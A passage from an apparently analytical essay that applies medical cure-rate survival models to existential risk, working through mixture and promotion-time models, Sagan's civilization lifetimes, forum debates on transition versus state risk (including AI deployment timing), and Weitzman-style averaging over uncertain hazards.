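The hazard for the whole population of worlds follows from the hazard of the susceptible ones, h_u(t). Over a short time Δ, a susceptible world fails with probability h_u(t)Δ and a secure world with probability zero. The population hazard is therefore h_u(t) multiplied by the share of susceptible worlds among those still intact:

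h(t) = h_u(t) × (1 − π)S_u(t) / (π + (1 − π)S_u(t)).

Suppose that the susceptible worlds face a constant hazard λ. Then S_u(t) = exp(−λt), and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by (1 − π)exp(−λt) gives

h(t) = λ / (1 + (π/(1 − π)) × exp(λt)).

The exponential in the denominator grows without limit, so the population hazard falls to zero even though each susceptible world faces a constant hazard. In the long run, the population hazard falls by the same proportion every century, as the defective Gompertz hazard does. Its total over all time is log(1/π), or about 0.69 when π is 1/2.

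In the running example, λ is log(3/2), or about 0.41 per century.

| Centuries | Susceptible worlds still intact | All worlds still intact | Population hazard per century | Chance that an intact world is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% | 0.16 | 60% |
| 2 | 44% | 72% | 0.12 | 69% |
| 5 | 13% | 57% | 0.05 | 88% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 51% | 0.007 | 98% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 50% | 0.0001 | 99.97% |

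Boag's patients seem to have behaved this way. He found that a constant hazard for the uncured women fitted slightly better than the lognormal curve, but he preferred the lognormal because it also suited other cancers. Maller and colleagues fitted a Weibull curve to the uncured women and estimated its shape constant k at 0.88, which they could not distinguish statistically from 1, the value for a constant hazard. On that model, an uncured woman who had survived five years was in about as much danger as on the day of her diagnosis. The death rate in the whole group fell because cured women made up a growing share of the survivors.

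A falling hazard in a large population is no evidence that any of its members is becoming safer, because the population hazard can fall even while the danger to each susceptible world grows. Suppose that the hazard of the susceptible worlds doubles every century and that two thirds of them survive the first. The population hazard then rises from 0.14 per century to 0.26 after two centuries, but drops to 0.01 by the end of the fourth because hardly any susceptible worlds are left. Those that remain face a hazard of 4.5 per century.

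### The chance that a surviving world is secure

Survival is evidence of being secure, because secure worlds always survive and susceptible ones often don't. Imagine 600 worlds, of which 300 are secure. After a century, all 300 secure worlds and 200 of the susceptible ones are intact, so a surviving world has a 300 in 500, or 60 per cent, chance of being secure. After ten centuries only about five susceptible worlds remain, and the chance is 98 per cent. In general, for a world that has survived to t,

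probability of being secure = π / (π + (1 − π)S_u(t)).

Maller and colleagues give this formula for patients. They describe a study by Engels and colleagues of more than 10.5 million cancer cases, which used the formula to estimate which former cancer patients were probably cured and could therefore reasonably receive an organ transplant. The formula can also be used to calculate how long a wait is needed to reach a chosen level of confidence. In the running example, a world must survive for a little over seven centuries before it is 95 per cent likely to be secure, and for more than eleven centuries before it is 99 per cent likely.

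The probability that a surviving world will never fail stays below 100 per cent as long as some susceptible worlds might also have survived. Felizzi and colleagues likewise note that doctors can estimate what share of a group of patients is cured but cannot identify any particular patient as cured.

How quickly survival raises the probability that a world is secure depends on how quickly susceptible worlds fail. Among surviving worlds, the ratio of secure to susceptible starts at π/(1 − π), and at time t it is that starting ratio divided by S_u(t). With a constant hazard, S_u(t) shrinks by a third every century, so the ratio grows by half every century. Suppose instead that the hazard of the susceptible worlds falls as c/(1 + t), slowly enough that they all still fail eventually, with the same 2 in 3 chance of surviving the first century. Susceptible worlds then remain hard to distinguish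 from secure ones for much longer. Ten centuries of survival raise the probability of being secure to only 80 per cent, and it takes about a thousand centuries to reach 98 per cent.

The starting value of π matters just as much. If only 1 per cent of worlds are secure, and the susceptible ones face a constant hazard that keeps the chance of surviving the first century at 5 in 6, then ten centuries of survival raise the probability that a world is secure from 1 to 6 per cent. If π starts at zero, that probability stays at zero however long the world survives.

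### Every defective distribution is a mixture

The defective distributions of the previous section seem to describe something else, since they contain no secure worlds, only a hazard that falls for every world alike. Mathematically, however, one can rewrite each of them as a mixture. Take any survival function S(t) that levels off at a value S∞ between 0 and 1, set π = S∞, and define

S_u(t) = (S(t) − S∞) / (1 − S∞).

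S_u(t) starts at 1 because S(0) is 1, never rises because S(t) never rises, and approaches zero as t grows because S(t) approaches S∞. It is therefore a proper survival function for a group in which every member eventually fails. Solving the equation for S(t) gives the mixture cure model, S(t) = π + (1 − π)S_u(t). Only one such mixture exists, because any such mixture levels off at π, so π must equal S∞.

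The Gompertz hazard that halves every century, with a surviving fraction of 25/36, gives the same survival curve as a mixture in which 25 worlds in 36 are secure from the beginning. The other 11 have a 5 in 11 chance of surviving the first century, and their hazard falls only from 0.83 to 0.69 per century, however long they last. Replacing that hazard with a constant one that keeps the 5 in 11 chance changes the survival curve by less than 0.4 percentage points at any time. The survival curve is therefore almost the same whether all worlds become steadily safer or none do.

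Amico and Van Keilegom rewrite another common family of cure models in the same way. They conclude that the two families are equivalent when the statistician assumes no particular shapes for the curves and doesn't relate a patient's chances to measured characteristics such as age. When such characteristics are included, the families can differ, because each restricts differently how age, for example, may affect cure and timing. That difference shows up only when there are many patients to compare, since a single survival curve fits both families equally well.

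### Three histories with the same survival curve

The survival curve of the running example could come from at least three different histories.

In the first, *fixed types*, half of the worlds are safe from the beginning, the other half face a constant hazard of 0.41 per century, and no world changes type.

In *steady improvement*, all worlds are alike. Each starts with a hazard of 0.20 per century, and people reduce it so that it matches the population hazard derived above, falling to 0.16 after one century and 0.007 after ten.

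In *random escape*, all worlds begin in the same danger, with a constant catastrophe rate λ, but each may also reach permanent safety, at a constant rate s. A world leaves the dangerous condition at a total rate of λ + s, so the chance that it is still there at time t is exp(−(λ + s)t). Of the worlds that leave, a share s/(λ + s) leave by reaching safety. Adding the worlds that have escaped to those still in danger gives

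S(t) = s/(λ + s) + (λ/(λ + s)) × exp(−(λ + s)t).

This is exactly a mixture cure model with π = s/(λ + s) and a constant hazard of λ + s for susceptible worlds. If λ and s are both 0.20 per century, the survival curve is the same as in the running example.

Felizzi and colleagues point out that a mixture cure model divides patients into cured and uncured at diagnosis, which may be wrong if a patient can be cured at any time, for instance after the disease has been stable for years. They still think the model gives useful summaries. They are right about the survival curve because, as in the random escape history, cures that happen at random later can produce the same curve as cures settled at the start. The model goes wrong only if someone uses it to identify which patients are already cured.

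The table compares worlds that have survived their first century. The last column assumes that all progress towards safety then stops, so hazards stay constant and no more worlds escape.

| History | Condition of the surviving worlds | Chance of never failing | Chance if progress stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed types | 60% safe, 40% at a hazard of 0.41 per century | 60% | 60% |
| Steady improvement | all at a hazard of 0.16 per century, and falling | 60% | 0 |
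| Random escape | 20% safe, 80% at a hazard of 0.20 per century | 60% | 20% |

In all three histories, 60 per cent of the surviving worlds will never fail. This share is S∞/S(t), which depends only on the survival curve. With fixed types, all of those 60 per cent are already safe. With random escape, 20 per cent are safe after one century and another 40 per cent will become safe later. With steady improvement, none is safe yet, and the worlds that will last for ever are no different at that moment from the ones that will fail.

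### What "secure" means in each history

Amico and Van Keilegom define a patient as cured if the event never happens to them. By this definition, every world in all three histories is either secure or susceptible, because it either never fails or fails at some point. But under steady improvement, only luck determines which worlds are secure. Two worlds could have identical hazards for all time, and one could fail in its second century while the other lasted forever. The survivor could be called secure in hindsight, but nobody could have found any difference between the two in advance.

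Ord's existential security is something that people bring about. They reach it gradually under steady improvement and can lose it by stopping too soon, while random escape takes them there in a single step and requires nothing more of them. Under fixed types, people don't bring security about, because some worlds are secure from the start. People only become more confident, as the centuries pass, that they live in one of them.

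The 98 per cent in the running example could be the result of ten centuries of successful safety work, but with fixed types the same figure arises even if nobody did anything useful in that time. Anyone who mistook one case for the other might abandon precautions that were keeping them alive or spend resources on precautions that had never made any difference.

An actual civilization probably faces both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody can change whether the laws of nature allow a cheap weapon that could destroy civilization, but governments could get better or worse at preventing people from building one. A probability π that combines the two kinds is enough to draw the survival curve, but we have to separate them to know how much of the risk people can do anything about.

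### Civilizations that last a century or a hundred million years

Astronomers used a two-type model of civilizations for the Drake equation long before anyone wrote about existential security. Frank Drake devised the equation in 1961 to estimate how many civilizations in the galaxy could communicate with one another. It multiplies the rate at which such civilizations arise by their mean lifetime, L. *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (Sagan, 1963) describes two extremes for L. Either a civilization destroys itself within a hundred years of becoming able to communicate across interstellar distances, or it learns to live with itself and lasts for more than 100 million years. Sagan thought a civilization that survives the first hundred years is unlikely to destroy itself afterwards.

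Sagan's other estimates imply that one such civilization arises in the galaxy every ten years. Fewer than ten would exist at once if all were short-lived, and more than ten million if all were long-lived. He judged that "at least a few per cent" are long-lived and took the mean lifetime to be about 10 million years, which gives about a million civilizations today. A few per cent of 100 million years is only a few million, so a mean of 10 million requires either a share nearer ten per cent or lifetimes of several hundred million years. The short-lived civilizations add less than a hundred years to the mean, so the result depends almost entirely on the share and lifetime of the long-lived ones.

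In the terms of the mixture cure model, Sagan's π is a few per cent and S_u reaches zero within a century. His civilizations therefore have only a few per cent chance of surviving their first century, compared with 83 per cent in the running example. Those that survive it are almost certainly secure, whereas survivors in the running example have a 60 per cent chance of being secure. He thought that century had begun on Earth within the few years before he wrote, so by his reckoning the dangerous period would end in about 2060. Not all of his failures are existential catastrophes, however, because he also counted a civilization as lost if it stopped being interested in communication. He also had no data for π because, as he admitted, not even one technical civilization on Earth had yet run its course.

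Sagan also left open which of the three histories he had in mind. A civilization that "learns to live with itself" after becoming dangerous resembles random escape. But he also imagined planets whose inhabitants settled their national conflicts and established a planetary government before they had weapons of mass destruction. Those civilizations would be secure from the start, as with fixed types. He reported a suggestion by the astronomer von Hoerner that the first messages between civilizations would include advice on avoiding self-destruction. In that case π would not be constant, because each secure civilization could help make others secure. Sagan did not need to choose between these possibilities to estimate the number of civilizations today, since only the distribution of lifetimes enters the calculation.

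Ćirković writes in *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* that early optimists about extraterrestrial life, including Sagan and Drake, usually assumed very long lifetimes for civilizations. He thinks it reasonable that a civilization which overcomes its "childhood troubles", such as the threat of nuclear war, and begins to colonize space could survive for millions or even billions of years. He considers it an open question in physics whether one could last forever. But he notes that if the lifetime L is infinite, the Drake equation gives an infinite number of civilizations, which makes no sense for a galaxy of finite size and age.

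The astrobiologist David Grinspoon proposed a change to the equation that avoids this problem. He supposed that some civilizations overcome every threat and become "immortal", and he replaced L with the share of civilizations that do so multiplied by the length of time over which they have been accumulating. The mixture cure model gives nearly the same result. If civilizations arise at a constant rate r, and the process has been going on for a time T that is much longer than the mean lifetime m of the susceptible ones, then the number in existence today is about

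r × (πT + (1 − π)m).

Grinspoon's version keeps only the first term. With Sagan's rate of one new civilization every ten years, a secure share of 3 per cent and 10 billion years of accumulation, the first term is 30 million civilizations. The second is fewer than ten if m is below a hundred years. The secure share π is also more informative than L about whether a civilization can last for ever, because L can be infinite even if every civilization eventually fails, in which case π is zero.

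## A finite number of dangers: promotion-time models and one-off transitions

A civilization can also have a chance of lasting forever because it faces only a finite number of dangers. Medical statisticians use a cure model of this kind for cancer, where the dangers are individual cancer cells that survive treatment. For a civilization, the closest equivalent is transition risk, such as the risk from building a powerful technology for the first time.

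### Leftover cells and fatal dangers

In the *promotion-time cure model*, a patient has N cells left after treatment that could still grow into tumours. *Cure rate models* (Yin and Ibrahim, 2005) defines a cell's promotion time as the time it takes to produce a detectable tumour. The patient relapses when the first cell produces one, and never relapses if N is zero. Amico and Van Keilegom trace the idea to work on tumour growth by Yakovlev and colleagues in 1993.

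The number of cells follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ, so a patient has exactly n cells with probability exp(−θ)θⁿ/n!. Each cell has grown into a tumour by time t with probability F(t), independently of the others. A patient with n cells is therefore still well at time t with probability (1 − F(t))ⁿ. Averaging over all possible values of n gives

S(t) = exp(−θ) × [1 + θ(1 − F(t)) + θ²(1 − F(t))²/2 + …].

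The series in brackets is exp(θ(1 − F(t))), so

S(t) = exp(−θF(t)).

As t grows, F(t) approaches 1 and S(t) approaches exp(−θ), the chance of having no such cells. The cumulative hazard is θF(t), which never exceeds θ. The hazard rate is θf(t), where f is the slope of F. Li, Li and Chen (2024) also derive this hazard rate in *Bayesian Inference of A Unified Estimand under Survival Models with Cure Fraction*.

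For a civilization, each cell corresponds to a fatal danger that will end the world on some future date unless another danger ends it sooner. The model can also allow for dangers that are not certain to be fatal, as most are not. If the number of dangers a world faces follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, and each is fatal with probability q, the number of fatal ones also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean θ = mq. An average of ten dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance of being fatal, gives θ = 0.5 and a surviving fraction of 61 per cent, as does an average of one danger with a 50 per cent chance.

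Dangers can also be of several kinds, each with its own mean number and timing. The mean total number of dangers is then the sum of these means. *Regression Analysis of Cure Rate Models with Competing Risks* includes a model of this type, in which each cause of failure has its own defective Gompertz distribution.

### How many of the dangers come early

The defective Gompertz distribution is the special case in which the waiting times are exponential. If F(t) = 1 − exp(−βt), then

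S(t) = exp(−θ(1 − exp(−βt))),

which is the Gompertz formula with a starting hazard μ of θβ. The surviving fraction exp(−μ/β) is therefore exp(−θ), and the ratio μ/β is the average number of fatal dangers. In the running example, when the hazard halves every century, that number is about 0.36. The hazard falls because fewer dangers remain, even if people get no better at handling them.

Other waiting times lead to other surviving fractions. Since exp(−θF(1)) must equal 5/6 in the running example, the surviving fraction is

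S∞ = (5/6)^(1/F(1)),

where F(1) is the share of fatal dangers that come due in the first century. If all of them do, 83 per cent of worlds never fail. If half of them do, 69 per cent never fail, and if only a tenth do, 16 per cent. The same good chance of surviving this century is much less reassuring if most of the dangers are still to come.

The dangers may well be delayed, because people have to invent dangerous technologies before anyone can misuse them. Li and colleagues use a Weibull distribution for the promotion times, which can describe such a delay. With a shape constant of 2 and a time scale of two centuries, the hazard starts at zero, peaks at 0.35 per century after about 140 years and drops below 0.005 by the end of the fifth century. The surviving fraction is 44 per cent. A defective Gompertz hazard can only fall, so it cannot reproduce this peak.

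Delaying every danger changes F but not θ, so it doesn't change the surviving fraction. Reducing θ makes eventual failure less likely. It also makes failure come later in the worlds that do fail, because they tend to have fewer dangers that could strike first. Suppose each danger has a 50 per cent chance of striking in the first century. Among worlds that eventually fail, 45 per cent survive that century if θ is 0.36, but only 27 per cent if θ is 2.

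These two effects make the model harder to interpret in medicine. Amico and Van Keilegom fitted it to data on their 286 breast cancer patients and found that older women did better. They could not tell how much of this came from a higher chance of cure and how much from later relapse, two effects that a mixture cure model can separate.

### Few dangers or many, independent or not

The Poisson distribution sets no upper limit on the number of dangers. Yin and Ibrahim put the promotion-time model into a larger family,

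S(t) = (1 − aθF(t))^(1/a),

with a between 0 and 1. At a = 1 this is a mixture cure model, and as a approaches 0 it becomes the promotion-time model. If a is 1/n for some whole number n, the formula also describes a world with at most n fatal dangers, each present with probability θ/n. When half of the dangers come due in the first century, the surviving fraction in the running example is 67 per cent with at most one danger, 68 per cent with at most two and 69 per cent with no limit. The limit hardly matters here, which is fortunate, because data seldom reveal it. Yin and Ibrahim used a melanoma trial with 427 patients as their example and remarked that most real data contain little information in favour of any particular a.

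The independence assumption can matter more. Amico and Van Keilegom note that the cells are all in the same patient, so their growth times may be related. Zeng and colleagues allowed for this in 2006 by multiplying θ by a random factor that differs from patient to patient. A civilization's dangers may also be related, since the same governments may handle one after another, well or badly. If the factor follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a tenth of the dangers come due in the first century, the surviving fraction is 33 per cent instead of 16. It is higher because worlds that get through the first century tend to be the competent ones, and their competence helps them with the remaining dangers.

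### Putting up the sail

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt described a world with a single danger in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that existential risk will soon fall to the very low level that a very long future would require. Cotton-Barratt thought risk per century was the wrong unit for much of the danger. In his example, people on a boat may fall off the side at any moment, but they may also fall in while putting up the sail, which they only need to do once. Not knowing when they will put it up is no reason to think the risk will stay high forever.

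He supposed that putting up the sail carries a 50 per cent risk and that the risk is otherwise practically zero. Nobody knows when the attempt will come, so he used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an event that has not happened in n trials. The trials are centuries, and he started counting one century ago. The chance of an attempt in the next century is therefore 1/3. If there is no attempt, it is 1/4 in the century after that, then 1/5, and so on. The chance that nobody has tried after N centuries is

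2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × (N + 1)/(N + 2) = 2/(N + 2),

because everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. An attempt has therefore happened with probability N/(N + 2), and half of all attempts are fatal, so

S(N) = 1 − N/(2(N + 2)) = 1/2 + 1/(N + 2).

After one century this is 1/2 + 1/3, or 5/6, the same as in the running example. As N grows it approaches 1/2. (Applying Laplace's rule to catastrophes instead of attempts would bring the surviving fraction to zero.)

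| Centuries | Not yet tried | Tried and survived | All worlds still intact | Risk over the next century for an intact world | Chance that an intact world never fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 17% | 83% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 7% | 67% |
| 10 | 17% | 42% | 58% | 1.1% | 86% |
| 100 | 2% | 49% | 51% | 0.02% | 98% |

A world still intact after N centuries faces a risk of 2/((N + 3)(N + 4)), which falls roughly as 2/N², fast enough that some worlds survive indefinitely.

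This history differs from random escape only in its timing. In both, a third of the worlds leave the dangerous condition in the first century, and half of those that leave are destroyed. But in random escape a third of the remaining worlds also leave in every later century, so fewer than 2 per cent are still waiting after ten centuries, compared with 17 per cent here. Every world here eventually leaves, but the average wait is infinite.

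Cotton-Barratt added that it is hard to name any particular century by which the risk will be very low. This is consistent with the table, in which the risk drops below 1 per cent per century after eleven centuries, because that figure is an average over many possible histories. In any one history, the risk is 50 per cent in the century of the attempt and zero in all the others. A world that has waited for 100 centuries without trying has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of being destroyed in the next century, but its chance of eventually being destroyed is still 50 per cent. The people in it would know that they had not yet tried, so the average would be of little use to them.

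### Dangers with only one trial

With the sail, nobody knows when the danger will come, but with other dangers, people may not know whether there is any danger at all. Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another post from the debate about Thorstad, discusses the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which put the yearly chance of extinction at 0.1 per cent. At that constant rate, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. Rendall finds this far too pessimistic, partly because some suspected dangers may not exist. He quotes the economist Talbot Page, who said of such a danger that there is only one trial: "Either the catastrophic hypothesis holds or it does not."

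Suppose the laws of nature already determine whether a planned technology will destroy the world, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it will. The total risk from that technology is then 1 per cent, however many centuries people use it. An independent 1 per cent risk in every century would instead give a total risk of 63 per cent over a hundred centuries.

Rendall applies the argument to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. It won't kill everybody if it is impossible, or if people survive its arrival. As AI has advanced, it has become harder to believe that superintelligence is impossible. But the possibility that people survive its arrival is enough to give the world some chance, provided that the danger then ends.

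Page's argument also covers only one hypothesis at a time. If scientists proposed a new suspected danger every century, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being real and fatal, the total risk over 100 centuries would be 63 per cent, the same as under a constant hazard of 1 per cent per century. In the promotion-time model, θ is the expected number of fatal dangers over all time, and it is finite only if new dangers eventually stop appearing or become much less likely to be fatal.

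### Nuclear weapons arrived once and stayed

In the discussion with Cotton-Barratt, a commenter who writes as titotal objected that society has always been in transition and asked why this transition should be different. He argued that the invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but one that created a permanent risk, which rises and falls with international politics. He saw no reason why future technologies should be different, and thought that this kind of lasting risk had only grown since early humanity.

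His example, nuclear war, is a human-made risk that depends on how long the weapons exist. It therefore also weakens an argument in *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on the same forum ("step risk" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for transition risk). The argument is that natural risks are typically state risks and human-made ones are more often transition risks, so most existential risk probably comes from transitions, since most of it is human-made.

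Cotton-Barratt agreed about nuclear weapons but thought that most of the risk from AI was a transition risk. He argued more generally that if no arrangement of society, at any level of technology, makes the risk very low, a very long future is very unlikely. If there is such an arrangement, a very long future depends on whether people reach it before a catastrophe. All the danger on the way can then count as part of one long transition, just as a freak wave may wash a sailor overboard while he is putting up the sail. To be confident that people will never get there, one would have to show that no such arrangement exists or that reaching it is vanishingly unlikely. He doubted that anyone could show that none exists, partly because error-correcting codes can recover a message even when some of it has been damaged.

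Titotal asked why the risk should not instead settle at about 1 per cent. Cotton-Barratt said it might, and that he would then not expect a very large future, though it could still be fairly large compared with the world so far. He cared more about whether people had any chance of reaching a safe state than about whether they were likely to. Titotal suggested that a gradual decline in state risk would work as well as a transition, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that the effect would be the same.

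By then they disagreed less about mathematics than about whether a safe arrangement is achievable. In reply, Cotton-Barratt explains why the surviving fraction might be positive, but gives no evidence that AI in particular will leave little risk behind. Rendall concedes that some risk may persist after superintelligence arrives, unless a benign system gains a permanent advantage over all its competitors. He still thinks treating AI as a state risk like nuclear war exaggerates the danger.

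### What a leftover hazard does to the surviving fraction

If a world survives a transition but a constant hazard remains afterwards, eventual failure is certain, as it is under any hazard floor.

In the sail example, suppose the worlds that survive the attempt face a 1 per cent risk in every later century. The chance of surviving 100 centuries then falls from 51 to 21 per cent. After 1,000 centuries, only about 0.2 per cent of worlds are intact, and almost none of those have put up the sail yet. In the long run, the surviving fraction is zero.

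The hazards left by several dangers add up. If a world faces two dangers on average, each with a 10 per cent chance of being fatal, and they leave no lasting hazard, the surviving fraction is exp(−0.2), or 82 per cent. If each danger leaves any constant hazard, only the worlds that never face one can last for ever, and their share is exp(−2), or 14 per cent. People have already built nuclear weapons, so if the weapons leave a permanent risk of existential catastrophe, Earth is not among that 14 per cent.

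A leftover hazard that fades is much less harmful. If it starts at 1 per cent per century and halves every century, it adds only 0.014 to the cumulative hazard, and the surviving fraction in the sail example falls from 50 to 49 per cent. Whether a danger is a transition risk or a state risk therefore matters less than how quickly the hazard falls afterwards. Another participant in the discussion argued that even nuclear weapons look like a transition risk over a long enough period, because the area they could destroy has shrunk and richer societies can cope better with a war. He put the present risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion per year. Even if that annual risk never fell further, the total risk over a billion years would be only 0.6 per cent.

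A transition can also end an older state risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post about when to put a superintelligent system into use, assumes that a successful system protects people from everything else. If people wait until time T, the surviving fraction is

S∞ = exp(−λT) × (1 − p(T)),

where λ is the background hazard and p(T) is the risk of using the system at that time. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce p but exposes everybody to λ for longer. If p falls at a constant proportional rate δ, the surviving fraction is highest when p has fallen to λ/(λ + δ). With the post's figures, a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a deployment risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, this is about 1 per cent. If deployment were as dangerous today as the sail, at 50 per cent, people should wait for just under forty years. The surviving fraction would then be about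 95 per cent.

A single government might not wait that long. The post points out that a government may care mainly about its own survival, which is less secure than humanity's. If it faced a yearly risk of 1 per cent, then by the same formula it should go ahead once the deployment risk had fallen to 9 per cent.

The calculation depends on a successful system removing every other risk for ever. If the system leaves even a small constant hazard of its own, the surviving fraction is zero whatever date people choose, so they can only compare dates by the chance of surviving for some finite time.

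## How prior probability on near-zero hazard governs long-run survival

Nobody knows what hazard a successful AI system, or any other lasting arrangement of the world, would leave behind. It might be one in a thousand a year, one in a trillion, or zero. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ, so no world becomes safer over time, but people don't know its value. Their beliefs about λ before they see how long the world lasts form a *prior distribution*, or prior, G. The chance of surviving for a very long time then depends almost entirely on how much of the prior lies near zero, and the chance of surviving forever depends on how much lies exactly at zero.

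### Averaging survival over the possible hazards

At a known hazard λ, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−λt). At an unknown one, it is the average of exp(−λt) over the prior. If G gives the probabilities g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on to the hazards λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on, then

S(t) = g₁exp(−λ₁t) + g₂exp(−λ₂t) + g₃exp(−λ₃t) + …

As t grows, every term with a positive hazard shrinks to zero, while a term with λ = 0 keeps its full weight. S(t) therefore tends to the prior probability that the hazard is exactly zero. This probability, called the *point mass at zero*, is the surviving fraction.

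The result also holds when λ varies continuously and an integral replaces the sum. At any time t, some positive hazards are so small that they have barely reduced survival. But the total prior probability of these hazards shrinks toward zero as t grows, so S(t) still converges to the point mass.

In the simplest case, a mixture cure model with a constant hazard for susceptible worlds, the prior puts probability π on a hazard of zero and the rest on a single positive value. Spreading the rest over a range of positive values changes how quickly the survival probability S(t) approaches π, but not the limit.

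### How much of the prior lies near zero

Without a point mass at zero hazard, the survival probability S(t) tends to zero at a rate that depends on how much of the prior lies near zero. By time t, most worlds with a hazard well above 1/t have failed, and most with a hazard well below 1/t are intact, so S(t) is roughly the prior probability of a hazard below 1/t. If the prior density of the hazard λ is proportional to λ^(a−1) near zero, S(t) falls as t^(−a) in the long run. A smaller a puts more of the prior near zero and makes survival fall more slowly. Lasting a hundred times as long is a hundred times less likely when a is 1, but only about three times less likely when a is 0.25.

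The gamma distribution gives an exact formula. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1)exp(−bλ), and the area under that curve is proportional to b^(−a). Multiplying the density by exp(−λt) replaces b with b + t, so the average of exp(−λt) is

S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a.

The table applies several priors to the running example, with t in centuries. Each prior gives a 5 in 6 chance of surviving the first century.

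| Prior on the hazard | 2 centuries | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known value, 0.18 | 69% | 16% | 1.2 in 100 million | practically 0 | 0 |
| Gamma, a = 2 | 71% | 26% | 0.9% | 1 in 910,000 | 0 |
| Gamma, a = 1 | 71% | 33% | 5% | 0.05% | 0 |
| Gamma, a = 0.26 | 75% | 53% | 30% | 9% | 0 |
| Half at zero, half at 0.41 | 72% | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The average hazard is between 0.18 and 0.26 per century in every row, so knowing it barely helps predict survival in the distant future. In the row with a = 0.26, b is 1 and the curve is (1 + t)^(−0.26). This is exactly the curve that a hazard of c/(1 + t) produced earlier, even though no world here becomes safer each century, as every world did there.

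### A tiny hazard that looks like security

A world with a small constant hazard of ε per year is hard to distinguish from a secure one until about 1/ε years have passed. If the hazard is one in a billion per year, the chance of surviving a million years is 99.9 per cent. It drops to 37 per cent after a billion years and to 1 in 22,000 after ten billion. If a forecaster moved their entire point mass from zero hazard to one in a billion per year, their forecast for the next million years would be almost unchanged, but the surviving fraction would fall to zero.

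The chance of surviving any finite period T depends mainly on the prior probability of hazards that are small compared with 1/T, whether or not they are exactly zero. The chance of survival is at least 37 per cent of the prior probability of a hazard below 1/T, because a world with a hazard of 1/T survives to T with probability exp(−1). It is at most the prior probability of a hazard below 5/T plus 0.7 per cent, because a world with a hazard of 5/T survives with probability exp(−5). Anyone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of lasting another billion years at a constant hazard must therefore assign at least 19 per cent probability to a hazard below five in a billion a year.

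### Stern's rate and Ng's rate

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the Stern Review's estimate of a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction is at least ten times too high. Rendall argues in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should adopt one much closer to Ng's. The arithmetic supports Rendall's conclusion if we take Ng's rate to be 0.01 per cent.

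| Years | Survival at Stern's rate | Survival at Ng's rate | Average of the two | Survival at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 64% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 0.002% | practically 0 |

The last column shows survival calculated from the average rate, 0.055 per cent a year. Using the average makes almost no difference over a century, but over 10,000 years it gives a survival probability 45 times too low, because it treats the danger as known to be moderate when it is either high or low. A known rate of about 0.017 per cent a year would give the correct figure of 18 per cent.

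Both estimates are positive, so the surviving fraction is still zero. Rendall himself would add something at or near zero, because he thinks it reasonable to give a 5 or 10 per cent probability to some development, such as a benign superintelligence or space settlement, that ensures long-term survival. If a person sets aside 5 per cent for a hazard of exactly zero and splits the rest equally between Stern and Ng, the chance of surviving 100,000 years rises from 1 in 44,000 to 5 per cent. A reader asked Rendall why he chose 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50. He replied that it was his subjective judgment, though he felt fairly confident that 0.5 per cent was too low. The reader had a point, since for long periods the answer is simply the number that Rendall puts in. (Whether any positive number is justified is a separate question.)

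### Weitzman's lowest possible rate

Economists know this result from the discounting of future money. Under a constant discount rate r, a dollar at time t is worth exp(−rt) dollars today, which has the same form as survival under a constant hazard. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered several scenarios for future interest rates, each with its own probability. His key insight was that one should average the discount factors, such as exp(−rt), and not the rates. The average factor then implies a single rate,

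R(t) = w₁(t)r₁ + w₂(t)r₂ + w₃(t)r₃ + …

where each weight is proportional to the scenario's probability multiplied by its discount factor at t. High-rate scenarios lose weight as their factors shrink, and in the long run the scenario with the lowest rate has nearly all of it. If the rate in each scenario is constant, R(t) falls continuously, at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the rates.

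Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future*, point out that the discount factor can also be read as the probability of surviving under a constant but unknown hazard, an idea they credit to Sozou (1998). Under that reading, w₁(t) is the probability of the first scenario given survival to t, and R(t) is the hazard a well-informed survivor should expect at t.

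Weitzman allows the lowest rate to be zero, but the probability of survival can still fall to zero when the hazard only tends to zero, as it does under a gamma prior, where the expected hazard is a/(b + t). Anchugina and colleagues study scenarios in which the discount factor is 1/(1 + ht). The rate tends to zero in every scenario, so Weitzman's result cannot distinguish between them. No single scenario dominates the average discount factor, which behaves in the long run like 1/(1 + Ht), where H is the probability-weighted harmonic mean of the values of h (one divided by the average of 1/h). For three equally likely values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, H is about 0.0164.

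The result also depends on the scenarios lasting. Weitzman notes that if interest rates tend to return to an average, but only very slowly, his conclusion holds for far-distant centuries and fails for "far-far-distant" millennia. The same demanding condition applies to existential risk. Suppose that each century has a 50 per cent chance of being completely safe and a 50 per cent chance of a hazard of 0.41. If the first century's draw holds for all time, half of all worlds never fail. If every century brings a fresh draw, the chance of surviving n centuries is (5/6)^n, and every world eventually fails. A person could have the same beliefs about any single century in both cases. Prior probability on zero hazard therefore gives a lasting chance of survival only if it is the probability that the hazard stays at zero.

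### Learning about a hazard that never changes

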